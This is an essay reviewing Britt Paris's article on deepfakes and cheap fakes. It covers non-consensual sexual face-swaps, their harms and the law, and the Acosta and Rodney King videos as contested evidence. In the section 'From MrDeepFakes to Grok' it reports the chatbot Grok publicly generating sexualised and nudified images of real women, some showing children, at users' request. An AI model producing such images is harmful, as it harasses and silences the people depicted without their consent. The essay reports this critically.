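# Britt Paris's "Configuring Fakes": Digitized Bodies, the Politics of Evidence, and Agency

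## The article, its data and the work it grew from

"Configuring Fakes: Digitized Bodies, the Politics of Evidence, and Agency" is an article by Britt Paris, who teaches library and information science at Rutgers University. The peer-reviewed journal *Social Media + Society* published the thirteen-page article in December 2021. It examines audio, images and video that misrepresent people, whether made with artificial intelligence or by means as simple as a false caption. Paris (2021) compared more than 200 examples from 2016 to 2021, asked what harm they do and what they mean for evidence, and suggested ways to give the public more power over the technology. This account relies on the article's published abstract and bibliographic record, so it does not include the full case list or references.

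Paris trained and worked as a journalist before earning a doctorate in information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles. She developed her work on fakes during a postdoctoral year, 2018–19, at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. According to her Rutgers University staff profile, *Britt Paris*, her research connects the political economy of information systems with questions about evidence and political action. That is, she asks who owns and runs the systems through which people learn things, and how those systems affect standards of proof.

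Audiovisual manipulation is the broadest term in this field. It covers any altering, staging or relabelling of recorded sound or images, with or without AI, that changes how people interpret them.

A deepfake is audiovisual material in which machine learning (software that picks up patterns from many examples) blends or generates human faces, bodies or voices. In June 2019 a video circulated on Instagram in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, seemed to boast of controlling the stolen data of billions of people. Two artists had made it for an installation by changing the sound of a real clip, and the fact-checkers at PolitiFact (2019) classed it as a deepfake. PBS remarked that the voice did not sound much like Zuckerberg's.

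A cheap fake can be made with ordinary software or none at all, for example by slowing footage down or hiring a lookalike. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan (2019) describe a video that manipulators passed off as showing other events at another time to support false claims of child kidnapping. The video helped set off violence in rural India. Forensic tools can detect little in such a clip because, as Paris and Donovan write, "there are no pixels out of order".

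The remaining terms come from the article's title and abstract. False personation means falsely presenting a real person as having said, done or been something. The Zuckerberg video is an obvious case, and a false caption can have the same effect on whoever is in the footage. A digitized body is a person's face, body or voice recorded as data that others can copy, alter and circulate. The politics of evidence is the social struggle over what counts as evidence, who may interpret it and who benefits from the result. Agency is the capacity to act, and in Paris's abstract it mainly means the public's power to shape the technical systems that affect it.

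### Fifty examples in 2018

Paris's interest in the politics of evidence predates her interest in fakes. Her curriculum vitae lists a 2016 article, written with three colleagues, on homicides by police officers in Los Angeles County and on "counter-data", meaning records compiled to challenge official ones (Paris, 2022). On 14 December 2018 she explained how this work connected to her research on fakes at a conference of journalists and newsroom technologists in Philadelphia. In *Britt Paris on media manipulation and the audiovisual fake*, Paris (2018) said that the gaps in police data show that data collection is primarily a tool the powerful use to maintain social inequalities. That work led her to ask what counts as evidence, in which settings, and whose knowledge people value, and she then asked the same questions about doctored video.

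For the talk, Paris had collected 50 examples over roughly a year. She went through them repeatedly and sorted them into what she called a "6p typology", six categories that she showed on a slide but did not read out. An accompanying rubric gave the intent behind the videos in each category, their impacts, and their implications, by which she meant the slower social effects. To fill it in, she traced who had held and altered a clip at each step (its chain of custody), and then how it spread across networks.

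Paris defined disinformation as falsehood spread on purpose to deceive for political reasons, and misinformation as error without that purpose. Sorting fakes by intent alone would leave a hobbyist who pastes a stranger's face into a video for practice out of the worst category, even though the stranger is no better off. Recording impact separately from intent accounts for that harm.

Paris spent most of the talk on two cases: sexual face-swaps and an edited clip that the White House used against the CNN reporter Jim Acosta. She used the 1991 footage of police beating Rodney King as a historical parallel. Only the face-swaps involved AI. She explained this choice by saying that deepfakes were one small category in a broader and more banal field that she thought "equally laden with risk". She also called manipulated video "second-order" disinformation because, she argued, an image is harder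 to check than a sentence, and a moving image is harder still.

The 2018 framework looks weakest where Paris defines audiovisual manipulation as changing recorded video to increase its novelty, often to support a political argument. Novelty is an odd test because a music video also increases it, and a relabelled clip may contain nothing new. The later report emphasized the audience's interpretation, which fits the cases better.

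In *More Tech Will Not Save Us from Disinformation*, an OpenNews interview before the conference, Paris said the project's practical aims were the rubric and better names for the different kinds of fake, so that journalists could convey the risks without repeating hype. She was sharply critical of technical remedies. She granted that checking a clip's metadata helps a newsroom with that clip, but said a general push for verification mostly produces more complete data on everyone who uses the system. She thought the trouble with fakes was less that people misread recordings than that "technology has been built to interpret people for the powerful".

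### The spectrum and four conclusions

Paris told the Philadelphia audience that she hoped to publish the report in April 2019. Data & Society released it that September, co-authored by Joan Donovan, another researcher affiliated with the institute. Paris and Donovan introduced the term "cheap fakes" and arranged the whole field along a line. Deepfakes are at the left end because they needed the most computing and the fewest people could then make them. Towards the right, the techniques become less technically sophisticated and more people can use them, ending with techniques that need no software.

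The spectrum puts two quantities on one axis, how sophisticated a technique is and how hard it is to obtain. Those went together well enough in 2019, but they don't have to. Once someone builds a machine-learning model into an app or a chat service, people can use a sophisticated technique with almost no skill. Paris had already said in 2018 that consumer-grade versions were available. Her list of press appearances includes a *Washington Post* story from October 2020 about an AI service that had turned thousands of women's photos into fake nudes. The spectrum is still a useful reminder of how much deception needs no AI, but it quickly became outdated as a guide to who can use which techniques.

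The summary of *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* has four conclusions:

- Decisions over what counts as evidence have historically helped the already powerful to defend their privilege.
- Only technical and social solutions in combination can address the violence of audiovisual manipulation.
- The public cannot gain agency over these technologies unless somebody addresses structural inequality.
- The violence will continue unless the groups most vulnerable to it can influence public media systems.

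The first conclusion is a historical claim that control over evidence tends to favour the powerful, and the other conclusions depend on it. Paris argues that, because of this tendency, detection tools used by the same institutions will leave the same people exposed. Without it, good detection software and a fair-minded court might be enough. The call for both technical and social measures is milder than Paris's position nine months earlier, when she expected the technical fixes then on offer to make matters worse.

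Paris and Donovan write, "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence." In their account, a new medium unsettles the rules by which people accept a recording as proof. Trusted institutions then redraw the rules, and for that they need experts who can tell them what a recording shows. The few who count as experts gain legal or economic power, or the power to set the terms of discussion. People with no say in the process, including people of color, women and LGBTQA+ people, face more harm as a result. Paris and Donovan say that photography and film both went through a cycle of hype, panic and eventual settlement, and that social media is now going through it faster.

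The report also contains the bolder claim that truth is "socially, politically, and culturally determined". In its strongest form, this claim would undercut the project, because calling a clip a fake implies that something happened which the clip misrepresents. A more modest reading is that social processes don't change what the camera recorded, but they determine what a jury or a television audience will accept the recording as proving. The argument about experts depends only on the modest reading.

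### What more than 200 cases can show

Paris wrote the 2021 article alone. By then she had begun using the word "bodies" in her titles. She spoke on "Bodies of Evidence" in 2020, and in January 2021 she gave a colloquium at the University of Pennsylvania called "Digitizing Bodies: the politics of evidence and avenues for sociotechnical change". The colloquium's title is close to the article's.

In the abstract, Paris describes the study as a comparative case study, a method in which a researcher describes individual cases along the same lines and looks for similarities and differences. Like the earlier work, it covers a broad range of material, from AI and machine learning to "unsophisticated methods". The collection is at least four times the size of the 2018 one. Its dates are slightly ambiguous, since "collected from 2016 to 2021" could refer to the dates of the examples or to when they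 were collected. The 2018 talk suggests that the dates are those of the examples, because its 50 examples were gathered in about a year. If so, the collection begins before deepfakes, since the first widely known amateur face-swap videos appeared in November 2017.

The article centres on a chart in which Paris categorizes the methods people use to produce and disseminate content featuring false personation, and the harms that result. The 2019 spectrum covered only production. Adding dissemination accounts for cases like the Indian video, where nobody needed to alter the footage and the damage came from sharing it with a false story. Adding harms changes the purpose of the classification, because the spectrum showed only how hard a fake was to make, which matters little to the person in it.

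The abstract then lists harassment, privacy and silencing alongside the politics of evidence. Silencing usually means that a person stops speaking in public, or speaks and goes unheard. These harms all fall on the person depicted, whereas most public worry about deepfakes has concerned the viewer, who might believe something false and vote accordingly. The two kinds of harm need different remedies. A "fake" label can keep a viewer from being misled, but it doesn't help a woman whose face is in a sexual video that everybody already knows is false. Paris had made the point in a *New York Daily News* headline in September 2019, "Worry Less About Politicians and More About Powerless People".

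How well 200 cases can support the article's argument depends partly on how Paris chose them. In 2018 she said she had picked her examples as "ideal cases" of the social and political questions around manipulation. This is a purposive sample, in which the researcher chooses cases for what they can teach. The abstract does not include the selection rule for the larger collection, but the word "comparative" and the aim of categorizing methods and harms suggest that it is purposive too.

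Such a collection is good for showing that something exists. A single well-documented cheap fake that led to violence is enough to refute the idea that dangerous fakes require AI. A large and varied collection can also turn up methods that a narrower search would miss, and it can show that quite different techniques cause the same harm. That last finding would be important for policy, because a rule aimed at one technique would not address the harm caused by the others.

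The 200 cases cannot show how common each kind of fake is, because the proportions depend on what the researcher looked for and what came to light. If 50 of them were sexual face-swaps, to invent a figure, it would not follow that a quarter of all fakes are, or that the share was rising. Reporters and fact-checkers notice fakes of famous people but mostly miss a fake that circulates among thirty pupils at one school, and its victim may have every reason to keep it quiet. A collection built from visible cases therefore probably undercounts the people Paris is most concerned about. Measuring how common each harm is would require surveying a random sample of the population or drawing posts at random from a platform that allowed it. The chart also cannot show whether cheap fakes do more damage in total than deepfakes.

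The article keeps much of the 2019 argument, including the refusal to treat AI as the dividing line, the concern with evidence and power, and the demand for public agency. The abstract gives more prominence to the person harmed and to how a fake reaches other people. It is also more openly constructive, referring to "ways forward that meaningfully promote justice". It does not mention intent, a third of the 2018 rubric, but the omission may mean little in a summary of about a hundred words.

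### Configuration and agency

The word "configuring" in the title may draw on its use in science and technology studies. Van de Ven and Plájás (2022), in *Inconsistent projections*, trace the term's history in that field to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University.

Suchman came to the idea by studying how people used a photocopier. In the early 1980s Xerox was advertising a large new machine as needing only a press of the green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman, then a doctoral student at the company's research center in Palo Alto, recorded colleagues on video as they tried to use it. They were scientists and engineers, and they had difficulties too. She concluded that they struggled because they were unfamiliar with this particular machine, and that better instructions would never remove the user's work of making sense of it. The copier's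 ease of use therefore depended partly on the user.

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman defines agency "most simply" as the capacity for action and asks how people and machines come to have it. She answers that it arises from arrangements of the two. Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia, which Suchman discusses in *Agencies in Technology Design*, gives an example. As a patient goes under, the capacity to keep the body alive passes step by step from the patient to a combination of practitioners, machines and routines, then back again afterwards, and no one person or device in the room ever holds all of it. A configuration is an arrangement of this kind, including the line people draw around it when they decide what belongs to "the technology". In *Configuration*, Suchman (2012) also uses the concept to notice how technologies give material form to shared ideas about what they are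 for.

Applied to fakes, the concept shifts attention from the clip to the arrangement behind it. The ability to make a woman appear in a video she never made depends on photographs of her that others can copy, software, somebody who wants to use it, a site that hosts the result and viewers who pass it along. That ability shrinks if any of these is missing. As they come together, she becomes less able to work under her name or speak in public. "Reconfiguring" would then mean changing the arrangement so that she and others like her have more say in it.

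This is only a possible reading of Paris's title. In its favour, her abstract refers to "reconfiguring the public's agency over technical systems", which joins Suchman's two main words, and Rutgers lists science and technology studies among Paris's approaches. Against it, "configure" is a common computing term and the abstract names no theorist. Suchman and Paris also use "agency" somewhat differently. Suchman mostly describes how capacities for action come about, whereas Paris wants the public to have more capacity to act.

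Suchman holds that spreading agency over a whole arrangement does not remove accountability, and she agrees with the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad that "accountability is mandatory". For Suchman, this means working out what an arrangement does and whom it benefits or harms, rather than simply naming an author, and she rules out abdicating that responsibility. Applied to a fake, her view would widen the inquiry to the company that hosted the video, but the maker would not be excused because the software, the host and the audience also played a part.

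## Sexual face-swaps and consent

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in November 2017 shared videos in which machine learning had put the faces of famous women, including Gal Gadot, onto the bodies of performers in pornographic films. (The transcript of Paris's 2018 talk gives the year as 2007, but this is a slip, since she dates the first AI-generated videos to 2017 elsewhere in it.) According to *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* (Pawelec, 2022), the user later published the code, and a community of hobbyists formed around the technique. The Reddit forum banned pornography, and the videos spread to sites such as Pornhub.

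Paris said these videos would not fool anyone who looked closely, but that this was "not necessarily the point". The makers were playing with machine learning and getting better with the tools. Their critics saw sexual fantasy, objectification and even revenge. Paris did not think a machine-learning hobby group was bad in itself, but she found it telling that this was the first thing such a group became known for. She thought the makers treated the use of women's identities against them as "a sort of unproblematic creative practice".

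### What the two people agreed to

A sexual face-swap uses two people, whom Paris called the "face actor" and the "body actor". The face actor is a woman who has appeared in films, posed for publicity stills or just posted holiday photographs. She agreed to let people look at those pictures, but not to appear in anything sexual.

The body actor agreed to have sex on camera for a particular production, and presumably for its sale. That agreement hardly extends to a stranger replacing her face and presenting her performance as someone else's. She had no choice in this, and the maker used her work to humiliate another woman. She is easy to overlook because viewers probably won't recognize her, so her reputation is safe.

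Paris said that having two people in one video makes lawsuits very difficult, and American privacy law helps explain why. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser sorted it into four wrongs: intruding on someone's private affairs, publicizing embarrassing private facts, putting someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness for one's own advantage. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that deepfakes fit these categories badly. The source pictures were often already public, an invented scene is not a private fact, and many makers want to humiliate or amuse rather than to profit. False light fits better, but it applies only once somebody publishes the video, and a maker who labels the video as fake has a defence.

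The other two problems Paris listed were responsibility and misogyny. She asked who is responsible for what happens to these women, both immediately and over time, and she thought the videos were entrenching a hostility to women that already thrived on Reddit, Discord and YouTube. Early numbers support her on the second point. Pawelec cites a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace in which 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, and all of those depicted women. That figure is seven years old and is a poor guide to today's share, since people now make deepfakes for many more purposes.

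### How a fake silences its target

Paris's 2021 abstract names harassment, loss of privacy and silencing as harms, and all three appear in the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. In 2018, after Ayyub reported critically on the ruling party, the BJP, someone released a pornographic deepfake of her together with her personal data. The video went viral and death threats followed. Pawelec recounts that Ayyub suffered anxiety attacks and heart palpitations, and later reported censoring herself. The video could silence her by making publishing more frightening, even if nobody refuted her journalism or believed the footage was real.

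Pawelec classifies non-consensual deepfake pornography as hate speech because it degrades people as members of a group, and she argues that it discourages women in general from taking part in public life. If she is right, these fakes also silence women who never appear in one but see what happens to those who do.

*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 15 women aged 18 to 45, describes a student who was silenced in a different way. "Riya", a 23-year-old in Rajshahi, was well known on campus for speaking out. Peers circulated sexually explicit images in which they had manipulated her face. She came under pressure to resign from every student organization she belonged to, and so lost the positions in which she had been heard. Her mother also told her to quit her studies. Riya wanted legal help but kept quiet because she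 doubted that the police could find the culprits and feared that a complaint would attract the press and provoke retaliation.

Sultana and colleagues' interviews support Paris in one respect, because they found that women faced blame and moral judgment even when people knew the content was fake. The interviews also complicate her account, because the women most feared how quickly others would accept a fake as credible evidence. The study cannot establish how common either reaction is, since it includes only fifteen interviews and recruited partly through participants' own contacts. It also records what women feared as well as what happened to them. Still, women seem to face both reactions, with some people taking the image as proof and others thinking less of the woman even though they know it is fake.

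### Use or deception

Paris's remark about fooling people was about what the makers wanted. The claim that the wrong lies in using someone's body, whatever viewers believe, goes further. The main rival view is that the wrong lies in the consequences. Viewers form false beliefs, and the woman loses her reputation or her job, or suffers distress. This view explains why a convincing video is usually worse than a crude one, and why it matters whether an employer sees it. It also gives a court harm it can measure.

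Kirkpatrick tests it with a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake from photographs a woman has posted publicly, using technology that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else will see it. Her reputation and peace of mind are unaffected, so anyone who thinks he has still wronged her needs an explanation other than harm.

Some philosophers appeal to a person's right to shape her own social identity, but Kirkpatrick points out that a man hasn't interfered with that identity if the video never leaves his computer. Story and Jenkins, who defend a view of this kind, accept this and say it is not obvious that someone who makes such a video and keeps it private does anything inherently wrong.

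Kirkpatrick argues that people have an interest in authority over what others do with their image, and that this authority matters for its own sake. A trespasser who leaves no trace still wrongs the owner of the house. Similarly, a deepfake maker wrongs a person by using her face without permission to depict acts she never chose to perform.

A second example is more persuasive because it doesn't need impossible technology. Someone uses a body double and a face-swap to copy, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor really performed. The content is accurate and already public, so the copy doesn't harm the actor's reputation. Kirkpatrick thinks the copyist still wrongs the actor, just as a forger wrongs the person whose signature he copies even if the cheque pays a debt that person owes. Labelling the video "fake" doesn't help, since admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

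Kirkpatrick's theory has two weak spots. Kirkpatrick concedes "a genuine intuition stalemate" with people who see a private deepfake as a sexual fantasy aided by technology, and offers the theory mainly to those who already think such deepfakes are wrong. The theory also draws an awkward line between deepfakes and other pictures. Kirkpatrick allows a realistic oil painting based on a celebrity's photograph, because the painter interprets the subject, whereas software processes her biometric data. By that reasoning, a skilled painter could make a sexual picture that its subject hates just as much without committing this particular wrong. It is also unclear how to classify a face cut out by hand and pasted onto a nude photograph. Paris would probably object to drawing the line at the use of an algorithm.

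Öhman's explanation is closer to Paris's. He argues that deepfake pornography is wrong partly because it belongs to a wider system that reduces women to sexual objects. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich white man depicted this way would also have a complaint, so the system explains how serious the wrong is and whom it usually affects, but not why it is wrong. That seems right, and Paris can accept it. Any victim can object that they did not consent, and power explains why most victims are women. Deepfake pornography can therefore be wrong even if it deceives no one, though deception often determines how much damage it does.

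### From MrDeepFakes to Grok

After 2017, making sexual face-swaps grew from a hobby into a business. The website MrDeepFakes opened in 2018 and had 12 million monthly users by November 2023. On its forum, people could pay others to make videos to order, mostly of public figures but sometimes of someone the buyer knew. The site shut down on 4 May 2025, while journalists in several countries were investigating it, and blamed a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with it. The law had already had some effect, as the site began blocking British visitors in April 2024 after the UK proposed legislation. In September 2025, an Australian court ordered a prolific former user to pay A$343,500.

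By then a much larger source was available in Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's AI company and integrated into his social network X. From May 2025 users were replying to women's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered picture publicly. The practice became a craze at the end of December. Reuters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes on 2 January 2026. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Grok produced an estimated 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five biggest deepfake websites combined. Some of Grok's images showed children. The company restricted the feature twice that month but left other ways to make the images, and people were still using Grok for sexual deepfakes in June.

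The scandal is the clearest support so far for Paris's view that such images can harm without deceiving. On X, the request often appeared right above the result, so few readers could have mistaken the picture for a photograph. The harassment was public and took place where the woman had been speaking. The scandal also supports Paris's point that women's identities are treated as free material. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, found that users had altered photographs of her, including one from her childhood, and she sued the company on 15 January.

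Other parts of the 2018 analysis are also dated. The hobbyist's excuse of practising machine learning doesn't apply to someone who types a request to a chatbot. The distinction between face and body has changed too, because a face-swap takes its body from one film, while a "nudification" tool generates a body from patterns in many training images. Pawelec mentions an early app, DeepNude, that worked only on pictures of women because its developers had trained it only on female bodies. The body actor is now one of many women in a dataset, and she would have even more trouble proving that anyone had used her images.

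### The law since 2018

Paris said in 2018 that no law or set of laws could undo the several kinds of damage these videos do. She also had little hope that legislators would hold technology companies accountable, especially in the next few years. Nearly six and a half years later, Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The House vote was 409 to 2, and President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025.

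The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The definition of a forgery covers images made with AI, ordinary software or any other "technological means", so Congress, like Paris, did not limit the category to images made with AI. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, began enforcing that duty on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

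American law no longer ignores sexual deepfakes, but the remaining gaps are close to the ones Paris worried about. To count as a digital forgery, an image must be "indistinguishable" from an authentic one to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. The Reddit videos of 2017 might fail that test, since by Paris's account they would not have fooled anyone who looked closely. A court would also have to decide whether a "fake" label, or a visible request to Grok, makes an image distinguishable. Congress thus made the capacity to deceive part of the offence, although Paris considered it irrelevant.

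The Act offers little protection to the body actor. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the person did not voluntarily expose what the image depicts "in a public or commercial setting", but she did. Without her face, she also may not count as identifiable unless she has a birthmark or some other recognizable feature. The commercial-setting condition would probably exclude the actor in Kirkpatrick's frame-by-frame copy too. These conclusions rest on the statute's wording, which a court might read differently.

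Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, and even sharing one may not be. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that a court could decide the word does not cover sending an image to one other person. Sending an image to one person can still do a lot of harm. A woman in the Bangladeshi study had used an app to make intimate videos with a boyfriend, and after they separated he sent them to her new husband. She was terrified that it would end her marriage.

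The Act also does not expressly let victims sue, as the National Association of Attorneys General noted in August 2025. A 2022 federal law allows lawsuits over real intimate images, but whether it covers deepfakes is unsettled. Some states, including New York, allow lawsuits over deepfakes. The association also reported critics' worry that people could use the removal process to take down lawful speech because it has no safeguard against false complaints.

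Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would fill several of these gaps. It would let victims sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares a sexual deepfake of them without consent. Labelling an image as fake would not exempt it, and damages would start at $150,000, according to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* by the bill tracker Semblen. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) described the vote as a response to the uproar. In mid-November, the House had still not passed the bill.

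Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited supplying or using AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provision as requiring consent "for that generation or manipulation", so it applies when somebody makes the image, which is also when Kirkpatrick thinks the wrong occurs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers must also build in safeguards such as abuse detection.

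The ban is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and its wording leaves some cases unclear. Grok's users made a great many pictures of women in bikinis, for example, which do not obviously show intimate parts. Canadian legislators faced the same problem in April 2026. They amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" AI images but voted down a proposal to include sexualized or humiliating ones, such as a picture of a woman covered in bruises.

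Britt Paris claimed that the law could not undo the damage, and that claim still looks right. Paris Hilton told reporters in November that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). Under the removal process, a victim has to tell each platform where to find an image, and the platform then only has to look for identical copies. Even a perfect removal system would not have restored Riya's place in the student organizations.

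## The Acosta and Rodney King videos as evidence

The other two cases in Paris's 2018 talk were the Acosta clip and the Rodney King tape. In 1992, lawyers for four police officers played the King tape in slow motion in court, and the jury acquitted the officers of almost every charge. Paris used the two cases to argue that footage becomes evidence only once people interpret it, and that those who already hold power can shape the interpretation.

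### From C-SPAN to the White House

At a White House press conference on 7 November 2018, an intern reached for the microphone CNN's Jim Acosta was holding. He kept hold of it, his arm touched hers, and he said "Pardon me, ma'am". The White House suspended his press pass. Sarah Sanders, the press secretary, accused him of "placing his hands" on the intern. According to Paris, Sanders posted a clip as proof about ten hours after the press conference.

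The clip came from C-SPAN's broadcast of the press conference. Somebody turned a few seconds of the broadcast into a GIF, a short silent animation. Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the conspiracy site Infowars, said he downloaded the GIF from the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, then zoomed in and saved it as a video. Paris traced the GIF to another conservative outlet, For America, but both accounts could be right if the Daily Wire reposted it. Watson tweeted the video with the words "You be the judge". The experts PolitiFact consulted found Sanders's clip identical to his.

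Experts and news outlets disagreed about what had happened to the footage. According to PetaPixel's *White House Slammed for Sharing ‘Doctored’ Video* (2018), an expert for the Associated Press thought someone had sped up Acosta's arm movement, and Slate found three duplicate frames just before the arm came down. Fortune (2018) reported that someone had slowed the clip. PolitiFact's experts saw no sign of a deliberate speed change and blamed the poor quality of the copy. Paris said the conversion to a GIF had dropped frames, which made Acosta look more forceful, but she also believed Watson had spliced the GIF back into the C-SPAN footage. Watson denied changing the speed. According to Valley News' *White House bans CNN reporter after confrontation with Trump* (2018), he conceded that the conversion might have made the clip "look a tiny bit different".

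Paris took the lack of sound as a sign of intent to deceive, but this is weak evidence. GIFs have no sound, so Watson's clip would have been silent whatever he intended. The better complaint is against the White House, which could have posted the full recording of its own press conference but used a blurry copy from Infowars.

When reporters challenged her, Sanders replied that the question was whether Acosta had made contact, and that "The video is clear, he did", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sarah Sanders Accused of Sharing Doctored Infowars Video of Jim Acosta* (2018). Every version of the video shows contact. But she had accused him of misconduct, and whether a brief touch counts as misconduct depends on its speed and force, which a choppy copy distorts.

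CNN sued, a federal judge ordered the temporary return of Acosta's pass, and the White House restored it within two weeks. Even the White House had failed to make its interpretation of the video prevail. But Acosta had unusual advantages: a complete recording from C-SPAN and an employer that could afford to sue. Private citizens usually have fewer resources to fight back. In early 2026, Courthouse News reported that President Trump's AI posts had included an altered photograph of an activist arrested in Minnesota.

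### How the defence used the King tape

Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, on 3 March 1991 after a high-speed chase. George Holliday filmed them from an apartment across the street. Sandra Ristovska, who studies video evidence, dates its rise in court to Holliday's 81-second tape, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026).

Four officers went on trial in Simi Valley, California, in 1992. The chief prosecutor said the tape showed "conclusively what happened that night". The defence made the same tape its main evidence, and *Contested vision* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 1997) explains how. Police experts told the jury that officers are taught at the police academy to increase force when a suspect is aggressive and reduce it when he cooperates. One expert then divided the beating into ten separate uses of force, with a pause to assess King after each. This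 made a new blow look like the end of a period of "de-escalation", presumably brought on by something King had done, rather than a continuation of the same beating.

The jury therefore had to search King's body for signs of aggression, and attention shifted away from the officers. Sergeant Charles Duke, an expert from the Los Angeles police, touched the screen to show that, as King lay face down, his leg was starting to bend and his buttocks had started to rise.

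Slow motion gave the jurors time to look for such movements. The lawyers split the tape into frames, and one lawyer argued that King had got up and charged an officer in the "hundredths of a second" between two frames, according to Time's *Anatomy of an Acquittal*. Unlike the people who saw Sanders's post, the jurors knew what the lawyers had done to the footage, and they also watched it at normal speed.

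Paris quoted a white juror who said the slowed video "made all the difference". Jurors' accounts in the press are more mixed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Juror Says Panel Felt King Actions Were to Blame*, one juror put more weight on what King did before the filming began, such as refusing to get out of his car. The same juror said the panel sometimes replayed the tape frame by frame while deliberating, so the jurors had at least adopted the defence's way of watching it. Another told reporters she believed the officers had used excessive force but could not identify specific blows beyond a reasonable doubt, as she thought the law required. Hearing the beating described as ten separate events probably made that harder.

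Experiments suggest that slow motion biases viewers, though not in a way that obviously helps a defendant. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. An action could look more intentional in slow motion than at normal speed. Reminding viewers how much time had passed weakened the effect but did not remove it, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. On this evidence, slow motion should have made the officers' blows look more deliberate, so it probably helped the officers only because the experts had taught the jury to watch King.

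### The same tape, a different verdict

The Simi Valley jury acquitted the officers on ten of eleven charges and could not agree on the last, an excessive force charge against Officer Laurence Powell. Riots followed in Los Angeles. A year later, federal prosecutors tried the four officers for violating King's civil rights. They used an electronically enhanced version of the same tape, but much else about the trial was different, as the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Relied Heavily on Tape of King Beating* (1993) shows.

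| | State trial, 1992 | Federal trial, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | No Black members; several had ties to law enforcement | Two Black members, one Latino, nine white |
| Prosecution's police expert | Testified only in rebuttal, after the defence's experts | Testified early in the case |
| Rodney King | Did not testify | Testified |
| Verdict | Ten acquittals, one charge undecided | Powell and his sergeant, Stacey Koon, guilty; two officers acquitted |

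The federal prosecutors also gave the jury another interpretation of the tape. They said King's leg had jerked because an officer had just hit it with a metal club, and that the officers standing nearby looked like men casually watching a beating. One juror said afterwards that the tape "basically speaks for itself", although the jury in the earlier Simi Valley trial had seen it and had not convicted the officers.

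The two trials are good evidence that the same footage can support opposite verdicts, but much weaker evidence that interpretation generally serves the powerful. According to Linder's *The Trials of Los Angeles Police Officers*, expert testimony helped convict police officers in the second trial, and King later won $3.8 million from the city. So many things changed between the trials that nobody can say how much the experts mattered. The burden of proof also helped the officers. A defence lawyer explained that his side's experts did not need to be better than the prosecution's, since jurors would wonder how they could be sure "when the experts can't decide". The burden of proof protects poor defendants too, provided they can get an expert.

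Paris and Donovan's claim in *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* is conditional. They write that when an expert serves the powerful, "power is consolidated, regardless of what “reality” is captured in media". The first trial is a clear example, but showing that this is the usual pattern would require comparing many trials with video evidence, including ones where the police were the accusers. Time mentioned other police-brutality videos that had failed to persuade juries, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) judged that videotape in court had so far "cut both ways".

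The King case better fits a narrower version of Paris's claim, that the police kept the authority to define acceptable violence even when two of their own went to prison. Both sides relied on Los Angeles police sergeants to tell the jury what force was reasonable, and the prosecution's expert in 1993 ran the department's training and self-defence unit. The courts had a reason for this, because the dispute was about what a trained officer could reasonably have perceived, but relying on police experts left little room for anyone else's knowledge.

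Expert interpretation is not necessarily trickery. In *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) warns against treating the King defence as a distortion of an otherwise neutral view. He argues that all professionals learn to interpret what they see. An archaeologist finds traces of an old building in dirt where a farmer sees soil for crops. If Goodwin is right, no court can do without interpretation, and Paris's objection has to be about who gets to interpret.

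### Whether viewers can see for themselves

The philosopher Regina Rini gives video a more independent role. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) sets out her argument before criticizing it. Someone who learns from a drawing has to trust the artist's skill and honesty, but a photograph can show things the photographer never noticed. Rini thinks video likewise lets viewers see an event for themselves, without relying on another person's word. Recordings can therefore correct false testimony, and people have more reason to tell the truth when a recording might contradict them. She calls this an "epistemic backstop".

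Video works as a backstop only if it doesn't itself depend on trust. Rini argues that once convincing deepfakes exist, viewers must either trust whoever made a video or estimate how likely it is to be fake, so a recording becomes something like testimony.

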